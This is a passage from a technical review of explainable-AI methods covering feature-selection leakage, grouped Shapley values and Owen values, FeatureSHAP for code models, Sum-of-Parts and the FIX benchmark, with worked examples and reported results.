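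Two tests could help separate these explanations. A tester could keep the features in a student's selected groups, replace all the others with those of another student, and rerun the whole model. If the prediction often changed, features outside the listed groups would be affecting it. The tester could also run each expert on all students. An expert that gives nearly everyone the same output is not using its group's features.

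### Limiting what the gate can pass on

Jethani and colleagues propose training the predictor only on random selections, not the selector's, so that it cannot learn a code. The selector trains alongside the predictor and learns which selections lead it to the right answer. On the digits, their system, REAL-X, was 93.8 percent accurate, and the separate evaluator was 86.7 percent accurate using REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists ranked four systems' explanations of 50 chest x-rays and almost always put REAL-X first.

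Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace unselected features with random values from other cases instead of zeros, which makes it hard for the predictor to tell which values are real. Their system listed the switch feature in nearly every case and took 5 seconds to run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and more than an hour for INVASE. It did worse on real credit card records with artificial answers. In the three tests with a switch feature, it found 87 to 96 percent of the important features, but 28 to 39 percent of those it listed were unimportant.

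Neither method transfers directly to InterpretCC. Random values would not hide which experts were selected, because only those experts contribute to the output. Training each expert on all students, as the credit model's developers did with their subscales, would make experts less likely to produce the same prediction for every student. But the gate could still select experts based on students' video use.

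Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive an exact condition for preventing leakage. Let S be the selected features, x_S their values, x_R the values of the remaining features and y the correct answer. A selector has no leakage if and only if

p(S | x_S) = p(S | x_S, x_R, y).

Once the selected values are known, the chance of making that selection must not depend on anything else. The gate in the video example breaks this condition. If two students have the same regularity record but one has high video use and the other low, it selects regularity only for the student with high use.

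A small example from the paper shows how much information can pass through a selection. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, although it never receives both features. A first feature of 1 would normally allow a sum of 1 or 2, but this selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so the sum must be 2.

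Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this by selecting features in steps. The first selection cannot depend on the case, because the selector has not received any values. Each later selection may depend only on the values of features already selected, and the selector can never remove a feature from the list. With student feature groups, the model might always start with assessment, add video use if the quiz marks are low, and then possibly add regularity. Video use could influence that last choice only if it were already on the list. The explanation would be longer than InterpretCC's, but it would include every group that affected the selection.

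Post-hoc explanations can leak too if the method uses the model's prediction to decide which features to show. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such a method can make the predicted answer look more likely than it is by leaving out features that are evidence against it.

### The three cell nuclei

A model's feature groups can have the wrong names even if the model has no leakage. The breast cancer dataset has 30 numbers for each of 569 patients, which software computed from images of cells taken from a breast lump. Swamy and colleagues describe these numbers as ten features for each of three cell nuclei. They give each nucleus its own expert to keep features of the same part of the tissue together, and their charts label the groups "Cell 1", "Cell 2" and "Cell 3".

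According to *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, by the dataset's creators Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), software measured ten properties, such as radius and texture, for each nucleus in an image. It then summarised each property over all the nuclei in three ways: the mean, the standard error, and the "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest. Each group of ten columns in the file therefore holds one type of summary across the nuclei, rather than measurements of a single nucleus. For example, column 3 is the mean radius, column 13 is the standard error of the radius, and column 23 is the worst radius.

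The mistake is easy to make. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) page, which the InterpretCC paper links to, describes ten properties of each nucleus but omits the sentence about the three summaries. Its column names, such as "radius1" and "texture1", could also suggest a first nucleus. Two other repositories, OpenML (2015) and KEEL, wrongly describe the data as ten features for each of three nuclei.

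If the researchers split the columns in file order, "Cell 3" contains the worst values. The model selected this group less often than the other two but gave it the highest average weight, 0.70. That high weight would fit what Wolberg and colleagues found in the 1990s, when their best classifier used only the worst area, the worst smoothness and the mean texture. They estimated its accuracy at 97.5 percent, higher than InterpretCC's 94.9 percent. A doctor who read that a diagnosis was based on "Cell 3" might look for one abnormal nucleus, while the correct name would direct the doctor to the most extreme nuclei in the whole sample.

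None of the paper's experiments could have revealed the mistake, because renaming all three groups would leave every weight and prediction unchanged. Removal tests would also give the same results, since they delete the same columns whatever the group is called. The teachers might have questioned a strange name, but they saw only student data.

A name can also fit some members of a group and not others. For the news articles and film reviews, software assigned each word to one of ten subjects from the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to classify books. It put "stars" and "meteor" in pure science, as expected. But the model relied heavily on the "language" group when it classified film reviews, and Swamy and colleagues suspect that this group collected words with little relation to any of the subjects, in which case "miscellaneous" would be a more accurate name.

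Names like these are easy to check. For "language", someone could read the words the software put there. For the cancer data, comparing the first and third radius columns would be enough. If the groups described three nuclei in no particular order, the third radius would be smaller than the first for about half of the patients. Under the creators' definition it can never be smaller, because the third is the mean of the three largest values and the first is the mean of all of them.

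## Shapley values for groups of features

InterpretCC's groups must be defined before training, but a developer can also use groups to explain an existing model. This requires a rule for combining the effects of a group's features into one number. For the student with irregular sessions, adding the attributions of the four session counts gave +0.35 for regularity. Other reasonable rules give different numbers when features interact.

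### Dividing a prediction among features

The usual starting point is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is what they produce. Imagine revealing a student's features to the model one at a time, in random order. The prediction moves up or down with each new feature. A feature's Shapley value is the average movement when that feature arrives, taken over all possible orders:

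φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ).

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the actual prediction minus the expected prediction when no features are known.

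Most models cannot run with features missing, so computing v requires filling in values for them. Some methods insert a fixed baseline value, such as zero. Others average the model's predictions over the values the missing features are likely to take, given the known ones.

### One player per group

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, keep Shapley's formula but put groups in the place of features, so that all the members of a group arrive together:

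φ_G = Σ_T [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] · ( v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ),

where K is the number of groups and T runs over every collection of the other groups. With 50 features, the formula for a single feature has 2⁴⁹ terms, about 560 trillion. With five groups it has 2⁴, or 16. The calculation shrinks by a factor of 2⁴⁵, which is more than 10¹³. Current software for R and Python, *shapr* (2025), computes these values from a named list of groups.

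The alternative is to compute every feature's Shapley value and add up the values in each group, which Jullum and colleagues call post-grouped Shapley values. This generally saves no work, because it needs all the single-feature values first, but fast approximations exist for some kinds of model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) uses one to explain neural networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast cancers from gene activity. It adds up the attributions of the genes in each known biological pathway, adjusts the totals because a gene can belong to several pathways, and reports genes outside all the pathways as a remainder. groupShapley, by contrast, requires every feature to be in exactly one group.

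Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to form the groups. Developers can group features by type. For house prices, the types might be the building, luxury amenities, location, surroundings and past sales. Developers can also use a clustering program to group features that vary together. Shapley values divide credit among strongly related features, so each may have a small value even if together they matter a great deal. Grouping them shows their joint contribution. In a workshop version of the paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* (2021), the researchers prefer grouping by type because clusters may have no practical meaning for a reader. They see no single correct grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction with several.

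### When the two methods disagree

The model f = x₁·x₂·x₃ multiplies three features. All three equal 1 in the case to explain, and an unknown feature counts as 0. As features are added one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the last one, then jumps to 1. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and adding the values for x₁ and x₂ gives the group {x₁, x₂} a value of 2/3. If the group counts as one player, it and x₃ each come last in half the orders, so each gets 1/2. Removing the group would lower the output by 1, which is more than either value for the group.

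For f = x₁·x₃, with the same inputs and groups, both methods give the group {x₁, x₂} a value of 1/2. The feature x₂ has no effect, and x₁ and x₃ each come after the other in half of the orderings.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the methods always agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the features in different groups are statistically independent. Each group's value is then its own function's output minus that function's average. Few real models and datasets meet both conditions. The methods can also agree when the conditions aren't met, as they do for x₁·x₃, which is not a sum of per-group functions.

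Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, work out which effects cause the disagreement. They study the remainder

R = φ(G) − Σ φ(xᵢ), summed over the features xᵢ in group G.

Their scores measure how much a group reduces a model's errors across a dataset, not how much it contributes to one prediction, but the algebra is the same. The separate effects of single features cancel out of R, as do interactions within the group and interactions between two features in different groups. Only interactions that involve at least three features and cross a group boundary can remain. The product x₁·x₂·x₃ consists of one such interaction, and its remainder is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

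Au and colleagues suggest measuring these interactions by the remainder, but the remainder can be zero even when they are present. For example, with f = x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄ and the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, both methods give each group 1/2, although all four features interact.

### Features that carry the same information

The methods can also disagree about a model with no interactions if features in different groups are related. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are always identical and average 0, and the model's output is x₃. In the case to explain, all three equal 1. Any one feature determines the other two, so the expected prediction rises from 0 to 1 when the first feature is added. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and adding the values for x₁ and x₂ gives 2/3. Treating {x₁, x₂} as one player gives it 1/2, because it then comes first in half of the orders.

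Both numbers give credit to a group that the model never uses, because Jullum and colleagues define v by averaging over likely values of the missing features. If v instead set every missing feature to 0, x₃ would get the whole 1 and the group would get nothing, which more faithfully reflects what the model computed. Jullum and colleagues object that ignoring the relationships between features can produce inconsistent explanations. Setting missing features to 0 also creates unrealistic inputs, such as x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0. Readers need to know which definition of v was used to calculate a group's score.

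Au and colleagues show that Shapley scores for overlapping groups can mislead someone deciding which data to collect. They simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features, in which the second group was nearly a copy of the first. The trained model used both of these groups, and their Shapley scores were 4.12 and 4.01, compared with 1.54 for the third group. But leaving out either of these two and retraining the model barely changed its error, because the other held nearly the same information, while leaving out the third raised the error by 1.01.

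Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much the two methods' results differ. They generated ten features, sorted them into three groups and then into five pairs, and compared the methods on 100 cases in each setting. For models that were weighted sums, the difference grew as the correlation between features rose from 0 to 0.9. Adding products of two features from different groups did not increase it, as expected from the algebra. The difference was larger with three groups than with five pairs. When features within a group had a fixed correlation of 0.87, a weak correlation between groups caused only a small difference.

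In one of their results, the methods differed greatly on a model with curved interactions between pairs of features in different groups, even though all the features were independent. The methods should agree exactly in this case, because every interaction involves only two features. The difference may be due to random error, since the researchers estimated the expected predictions from 1,000 random draws.

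### How splitting one group changes another's score

If each group is one player, a group's score depends on how the developer grouped the other features. In the product x₁·x₂·x₃, x₃ gets 1/2 when x₁ and x₂ form a group but 1/3 when they are separate, even though neither the model nor x₃ has changed. If x₃ were an applicant's race, a developer could make it look less important by splitting the other features into more groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against comparing scores from different groupings.

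Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, found the same weakness in payments for training data. If each supplier's data counts as one player, a supplier can often raise its total payment by dividing the data among several shell companies. Lee and colleagues prove that adding up the individual values is the only rule that meets five conditions. One condition, which they call faithfulness, is that a group's value must not depend on how anyone divides the rest of the data. Faithfulness in this sense is different from describing a model accurately.

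The proof concerns sets of data points, but the mathematics applies equally to features. Jullum and colleagues claim there is "no reason to prefer" adding up the Shapley values of individual features, because of the computation it requires and because the sums are not Shapley values of the game between groups. The proof weakens that claim. When a developer chooses the groups and has an interest in the result, adding up removes one way to manipulate the explanation, although the developer can still hide race inside a group called "socioeconomic factors".

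### Opposite effects inside a group

Let f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃, again with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The features have Shapley values of 1, −1 and 1. The group {x₁, x₂} gets 0 whichever method the developer uses, because the model has no interactions. This is accurate for the group as a unit, since setting both features to 0 would leave the output unchanged. But setting only one of them to 0 would change the output by 1, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that neither feature had an effect.

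A feature's positive and negative effects can cancel even without groups. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three features, each of which raises the output in some combinations and lowers it just as much in others. All three Shapley values are zero, although the output varies. This cannot happen if adding a feature never lowers the output and sometimes raises it.

One remedy is to ignore the signs. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of patient data, averages each feature's absolute Shapley value across many patients, then averages the results over the group. For the single case above, this would give {x₁, x₂} a score of 1. Such scores no longer show whether a group raises or lowers the prediction, nor do they add up to it, and averaging lowers the score of a large group in which only one feature matters. Another remedy is to set negative values to zero before adding, as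 *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) does for passages of text. This would also give the group a score of 1, but it discards the evidence against the prediction.

Owen values keep more information than groupShapley values. They first divide the prediction between the groups in the same way, and then divide each group's share among its features.

| Method | f = x₁·x₂·x₃ | f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ |
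|---|---|---|
| Single-feature Shapley values | x₁: 1/3; x₂: 1/3; x₃: 1/3 | x₁: 1; x₂: −1; x₃: 1 |
| Added up by group | {x₁, x₂}: 2/3; x₃: 1/3 | {x₁, x₂}: 0; x₃: 1 |
| Each group as one player | {x₁, x₂}: 1/2; x₃: 1/2 | {x₁, x₂}: 0; x₃: 1 |
| Owen values | x₁: 1/4; x₂: 1/4; x₃: 1/2 | x₁: 1; x₂: −1; x₃: 1 |

In the subtraction example, the Owen values show the two opposite effects that cancel to give the group a value of zero. They also take much less computation than ordinary single-feature Shapley values. With five groups of ten features, each Owen value has 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 8,192 terms instead of 560 trillion. However, features with identical roles can get different credit when they belong to groups of different sizes, as x₁ and x₃ do in the product.

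Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simple fraud detector. Three of its signals suggest that a stranger has logged in to the account: a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Treating these signals as one player shows how much the suspicious login contributed overall. An investigator who wants to know which of the three signals to check needs the Owen values.

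### Car insurance and gene activity

Jullum and colleagues applied groupShapley to 10,302 car insurance records with 23 features. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees, to predict whether a customer would make a claim. Its AUC was 0.815 in tenfold cross-validation, and 0.835 on a separate tenth of the data in the workshop version. The average predicted probability of a claim was 27.3 percent, so each customer's group values add up to the difference between their predicted probability and that average.

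The features were divided into three groups. Personal information included age, income, gender, job, children and distance to work. Track record included past claims and penalty points. Car information included the car's type and value.

| Customer | Main effects on the predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Single mother of four, two of whom drive; 27 miles to work; one recent claim | Personal information raised it most |
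| Father aged 37; licence revoked in the past seven years; ten penalty points | Track record raised it strongly |
| Doctor aged 60; red sports car; three recent claims | Personal information lowered it; track record and, less strongly, the car raised it |
| Woman aged 50 with a PhD; minivan; 42 miles to work; no claims | All three groups lowered it |

The researchers find the single mother's result unsurprising, given her long drive to work and two young drivers. However, the group value cannot show that these features were responsible, because the group has at least a dozen features, including her gender and income. The fourth customer drives even further to work, yet her personal information lowered her risk. Either the model treats distance differently in the two cases or other features outweighed it, and the group values cannot show which.

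The workshop version suggests keeping a feature of special interest as its own player and grouping the rest. That would answer the question about distance, but it could also change the other groups' scores.

Grouping is harder to avoid with thousands of features. Another example in the workshop version used data on 22,283 genes in 127 people, 85 of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers sorted the genes into 50 published gene sets and dropped genes that belonged to none. The trained model gave weight to 45 genes from 23 of the sets. Even 23 sets allow more than eight million combinations, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from a sample of 5,000 combinations and accepted some error. The model separated patients from healthy people perfectly in a test of only 27 people.

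### Groups of words

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that Shapley players can be units of any size, such as words instead of tokens or whole images instead of pixels.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a method that uses units larger than tokens to explain models that write or summarise code. FeatureSHAP splits a prompt into segments, such as the description of the task or a rule about capital letters. A language model divides the prompt, and the software checks that the segments join to reproduce it exactly. For code, a parser splits the text between statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes different combinations of segments, reruns the model and measures how closely each new output resembles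 the original output. A prompt of 200 tokens might have eight segments, which reduces the possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts, including one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the inserted sentence should score near zero. Each prompt's scores add up to 1. Across four models and two tasks, the irrelevant sentence averaged 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores.

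In a harder test, the researchers inserted a segment from another programming prompt. This time, they also had GPT-5-mini estimate the scores from the prompt and the output, without rerunning the model. GPT-5-mini's average scores for the irrelevant segment were 0.014 to 0.031, and FeatureSHAP's were 0.009 to 0.035. Statistical tests favoured FeatureSHAP in six of the eight comparisons, but the margins were small. A method that never examines the model can therefore nearly match FeatureSHAP by judging what looks relevant. This makes the test weak evidence of faithfulness, and the test also doesn't show whether the relevant segments got the right scores.

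Vitale and colleagues then showed six explanations to 37 software engineers and researchers from their own academic network, who found them helpful. In one question, they asked participants whether the most strongly highlighted segments were the most important. They treat the answers as a measure of faithfulness, but the answers measure plausibility.

Unlike the credit and insurance models, language models often choose their words partly at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the Shapley values may then fail to add up to the total, because the calculation uses the output for each combination of segments several times and each run can give a different output. Reusing the first output for each combination restores the sum, but the scores still depend on which output the model produced first.

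Researchers also disagree about how large the units should be. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores each sentence by averaging the attributions of its tokens. A decisive word therefore counts for less in a long sentence than in a short one. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues for scoring tokens instead, because one sentence can contain several pieces of information. In "the patient has a fever but no cough", the fever might raise the probability of a flu diagnosis and the missing cough might lower it. A sentence score near zero would hide both effects.

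## Groups learned by the model, and whether experts recognise them

When the groups are sentences, subscales or course topics, people choose them before computing the explanation. Photographs and maps of the sky have no ready-made groups, because the pixels that belong together differ between images. ACE handled this by clustering image segments after training. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes grouping part of the prediction, so the model learns which pixels to group for each input. People supply only the correct answers. Because nobody chose the groups, they may mean nothing to the specialists who read the explanation.

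### Predictions built as sums

Sum-of-Parts belongs to a family called self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. These networks compute

f(x) = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ · h(x)ᵢ,

where each h(x)ᵢ is a quantity that people are supposed to understand and θ(x)ᵢ is its weight. A linear regression has the same form with fixed weights. Here the network works out new weights for every input, and the terms still add up exactly to the prediction.

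You and colleagues study networks in which each h receives only one subset of the input features, Gᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ).

The term αᵢ = θ(x)ᵢ · h(x_Gᵢ) is the contribution of the feature subset Gᵢ. If every subset contains one feature, the contributions are single-feature attributions. InterpretCC also fits this form, with groups that people chose.

### Why a product defeats single-feature attributions

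Contributions can add up to the right prediction for the full input and still misdescribe what the model would do with part of it. To measure this, You and colleagues start from an input of zeros and insert a set of features S. The insertion error is

| f*(x_S) − f*(0) − Σ αᵢ |, summed over the groups Gᵢ that lie entirely inside S.

Here f* is the function that the contributions should describe, and x_S is the input with every feature outside S set to zero. The total insertion error is the sum of the errors over all possible sets S.

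For f* = x₁·x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, inserting either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each should have an attribution of 0. Inserting both raises the output to 1, so the attributions should also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0. Any choice of attributions therefore has a total error of at least 1 across these three cases. Attributions of ½ and ½ are wrong by ½ for each feature alone, while attributions of 0 and 0 are wrong by 1 for the pair. A single group {x₁, x₂} with a contribution of 1 has no error, because it counts only when both features are present.

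For a single product, the lowest possible total never exceeds 1, however many features it multiplies. You et al. therefore base their main theorem on two products that share features. The smallest example is f* = x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃, again with every input equal to 1.

| Features inserted | True output | Attributions of 0, 1 and 0 | Groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₃ alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
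| x₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The attributions in the third column have a total error of 2, the lowest that single features can reach. They assign all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁ or x₃, although setting either of those to zero would halve the output. The two groups, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, have no error. One large group {x₁, x₂, x₃} would do no better than single features, since it would not account for the output of 1 that each pair produces. The correct groups share x₂, but InterpretCC and groupShapley don't allow groups to overlap.

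### What the theorems assume

The lower bound applies to a sum of two products of features that are each 0 or 1, with missing features counted as 0. The features come from three sets of equal size. One product uses the first and second sets, and the other uses the second and third. You et al. computed the bound for up to 20 features and found that it grew roughly exponentially. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this growth continues.

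Each added feature also doubles the number of sets S, which makes the growth less serious. With 18 features there are 262,144 sets, and both products are zero for nearly all of them. Even an explanation that gives every feature an attribution of 0 has a total error of only 128, or about 0.0005 per set.

Single-feature attributions do worse when features are removed instead of inserted. In a product of 20 features that all equal 1, removing any one feature or combination of features lowers the output by 1. Each feature would therefore need an attribution of 1, and the attributions in every combination would also have to sum to 1, which is impossible. You and colleagues fitted a curve to these errors that gives a total error of about 185,000 over a million sets, or 0.18 per set.

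The bounds apply to insertion error, not prediction error, though You et al. present them as limits on how well such networks can perform. The weights θ(x) can depend on the whole input, so a network could compute x₁·x₂ perfectly while attributing half of the result to each feature. Its attributions would be wrong only about partial inputs. Neural additive models, however, are limited in accuracy, because each term depends on a single feature and no sum of such terms equals a product.

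A second theorem shows that if f* is a polynomial whose terms use m different sets of features, m groups are enough to bring both the insertion and the deletion error to zero, provided the groups match those sets exactly. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them. Nobody knows which polynomial, if any, would describe a task such as recognising a beagle.

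### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

Sum-of-Parts starts from a model that somebody has already trained, called the backbone. For photographs this is a vision transformer, a network that divides each picture into 196 square patches. A prediction then takes four steps:

1. A generator reads the whole photograph and scores the patches in up to 20 different ways. From each set of scores it keeps the top 20 percent, about 39 patches, as one group. The groups can overlap.
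2. The backbone makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other patches blacked out. The backbone is frozen, which means that training no longer changes it.
3. A selector compares the backbone's internal numbers for each group with the class in question and gives the group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly 0.
4. The model adds up the weighted predictions.

In symbols,

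f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · h(gᵢ ⊙ x),

where gᵢ is a mask with a 1 for every patch in group i and a 0 for every other patch, ⊙ applies the mask to the photograph, h is the backbone, and cᵢ is the selector's weight.

Suppose the backbone gives "beagle" a score of 6 from the group covering the dog's head, 4 from the group covering its body and 1 from the group covering the grass. If the selector's weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the final score is 5, with 3 from the head and 2 from the body.

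The masks are all-or-nothing because a dimmed patch could still give the backbone information. As with InterpretCC's gate, all-or-nothing choices are hard to train, so during training You and colleagues multiply each group's contribution by the attention on the chosen patches minus the attention on the rest. This number depends on the scores, so if a group helps the prediction, training raises the scores of its patches.

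The method needs no labelled groups, but it runs the backbone 20 times for each image. Five groups worked about as well as 20 on the photographs. With two, the error was six percentage points higher than with five.

### The cost in accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. ImageNet-S contains photographs with outlined objects, and CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter in the universe. MultiRC contains passages with a question and a proposed answer, which the model must judge true or false.

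| Task | Unrestricted backbone | Sum-of-Parts | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, share wrong | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| CosmoGrid, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| MultiRC, share wrong | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Sum-of-Parts matched or beat all 14 competing methods, but its error was nearly three times the backbone's on both kinds of image. On photographs, it lost far more accuracy than FaCT.

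The comparison with competitors also gives Sum-of-Parts an advantage. Most competitors are post-hoc methods, which You and colleagues converted into models by giving the backbone only the 20 percent of features that the method ranked highest. Each converted method therefore had one group, while Sum-of-Parts had up to 20, which together could cover the whole picture. With two groups, Sum-of-Parts would have an error of about 33 percent on the photographs, slightly worse than the best competitor with one.

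### Do the masks give away the answer?

A model that selects part of its input can encode the answer in which parts it selects, as L2X did with single pixels. You et al. tested for this by training new networks to name the object in a photograph from the masks alone, without any pixels. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

With masks from Sum-of-Parts, a convolutional network, a common type of image model, was right 0.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. With masks from FullGrad, one of the post-hoc methods, it was right 13.4 percent of the time. A simple linear classifier was right 2.6 percent of the time with the Sum-of-Parts masks, or 26 times as often as guessing. The masks therefore carry some information about the class, but far too little to account for the model's 73 percent accuracy.

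The frozen backbone is a further safeguard because it could not learn a code. However, like InterpretCC's gate, the generator reads the whole input before choosing groups, so patches outside every group could still affect the prediction. A test that uses masks without pixels would not reveal this.

In removal and retention tests on photographs, Sum-of-Parts did better than every competitor. On the text task, it did best at retention but worst at removal. You et al. think removal tests are unfair to models that use several groups. If a picture shows many flowers and the model averages over all of them, deleting the most important flower changes little, even when the explanation correctly gave that flower a small weight.

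The groups matched outlined objects fairly well. On average, the area shared by a group and the object was 63 percent of the area they covered together, compared with 51 percent for the next best method. On the text task, the groups' overlap with the passages people had marked as evidence was only 18 percent. When crowd workers used the groups for each of four classes to guess which class the model had predicted, no method was clearly best.

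### Voids and clusters

You and colleagues also worked with cosmologists, because recognising a dog takes no expertise. The networks in this task predict two numbers that describe the early universe. Ω_m is the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈ measures how unevenly that matter is spread. Cosmologists can't measure either number directly, but they can map matter by the way it distorts the shapes of about 100 million galaxies. They train the networks on simulated maps for which both numbers are known, and they want to find out which structures in a map the predictions depend on.

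The candidates are voids, which are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, which are small and very dense. The voids that Sum-of-Parts used had an average weight of 50.7 percent for Ω_m and 41.5 percent for σ₈, compared with 34.0 and 28.5 percent for clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100 percent, so the model predicted from a single group covering a fifth of the map, whereas clusters usually shared the weight with other groups. Matilla and colleagues had already found in 2020, using post-hoc explanations, that voids matter most on maps with little noise.

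How much we can learn about clusters from this result depends on how the researchers labelled the groups. A group counted as a void if more than 60 percent of its pixels were below average density and its total density was also below average. It counted as a cluster if more than 1.5 percent of its pixels were at least three standard deviations above average. A group has about 870 pixels, so 14 bright ones were enough to make it a cluster, and the prediction might have depended on the other 856. You et al. also ask whether the result for voids is surprising, since voids cover much more of the sky than clusters. The weights describe the Sum-of-Parts model, which is much less accurate than the network it was built from.

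### Scoring groups against experts' criteria

The cosmologists' thresholds are useful because a computer can apply them to any group on any map. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with Sum-of-Parts, turned this idea into a general test. Experts in each field state once what makes a group of features meaningful, and software then scores the groups that a method produces.

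The experts' criterion is a formula for four of the benchmark's six datasets. For the other two, the groups are compared with outlines of anatomical structures, so every test image still needs labels. Surgeons outlined the organs in 1,015 images of gallbladder operations. Jin and colleagues could not find suitable human outlines for the 28,868 chest x-rays, so they used outlines from a pretrained model.

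ExpertAlign(g, x) is the score, from 0 to 1, that the criterion gives to group g on input x. The overall score for a set of groups is

FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ [ average of ExpertAlign(g, x) over the groups g that contain feature i ],

where d is the number of features, and a feature that belongs to no group scores 0. Suppose an input has four features. One group contains the first two and scores 0.9, and another contains the second and third and scores 0.5. The features then score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and their average is 0.525. Repeating a perfect set of groups can't raise the score, and leaving features out lowers it.

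On the maps of matter, a good group consists mostly of void or mostly of cluster. If v and c are the shares of its pixels that belong to voids and clusters, and p = v/(v + c) and q = c/(v + c), then

ExpertAlign = (v + c) · ½ (2 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

The first factor is the share of pixels that belong to either structure. The second is 1 for a group with only one kind of structure and ½ for an even mix, although the paper's text gives 0 for an even mix. One group in the paper has 86.3 percent void pixels and 0.8 percent cluster pixels, so the product of the two factors is about 0.84.

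Jin and colleagues tested common ways of forming groups, including image segmentation, clustering and dividing text into words or sentences. They also tried random groups and a single group containing the whole input.

| Task | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (Segment Anything) |
| Chest x-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift segmentation) |
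| Maps of matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed segmentation) |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Politeness of messages | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) |
| Emotion in comments | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |

The scores can be compared only within a row, because the criteria differ between rows. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. On both text tasks, leaving the words ungrouped worked best.

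Some of the scores reflect the criteria more than the methods. On the surgery images, a single group containing the whole picture outscored every real method, although it would be useless to a surgeon. It scored 0.465 because the largest outlined region fills about that share of an average picture. On the maps of matter, almost every method, including random selection, scored about 0.55. More than half of a typical map probably lies below average density, so nearly any group consists mostly of void. A cosmologist would presumably distinguish a random scatter of dark pixels from an actual void, but the formula doesn't account for where the pixels are.

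Sum-of-Parts was not among the methods tested. The Sum-of-Parts paper reports a related measure, which counts how often a group passes the thresholds for a void or a cluster. Sum-of-Parts scored 0.65 on this measure, against 0.53 for the next best method.

Criteria that need no experts can favour different groups from those experts recognise. *Evaluating Groups of Features via Consistency, Contiguity, and Stability* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2024) defined the three properties in its title and found that plain square patches did better on them than modern segmentation tools. In the FIX tests, square patches scored 0.033 on the surgery images and 0.100 on the chest x-rays, far below Segment Anything on both.

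A high FIXScore is also not evidence of faithfulness, since the formula doesn't use the model's predictions. If a model diagnosed skin cancer from a ruler in the photograph, a faithful explanation would show the ruler, but a criterion written by dermatologists should give that group a low score. The benchmark can show that a method produces groups experts would recognise, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the model used them.

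### Written explanations

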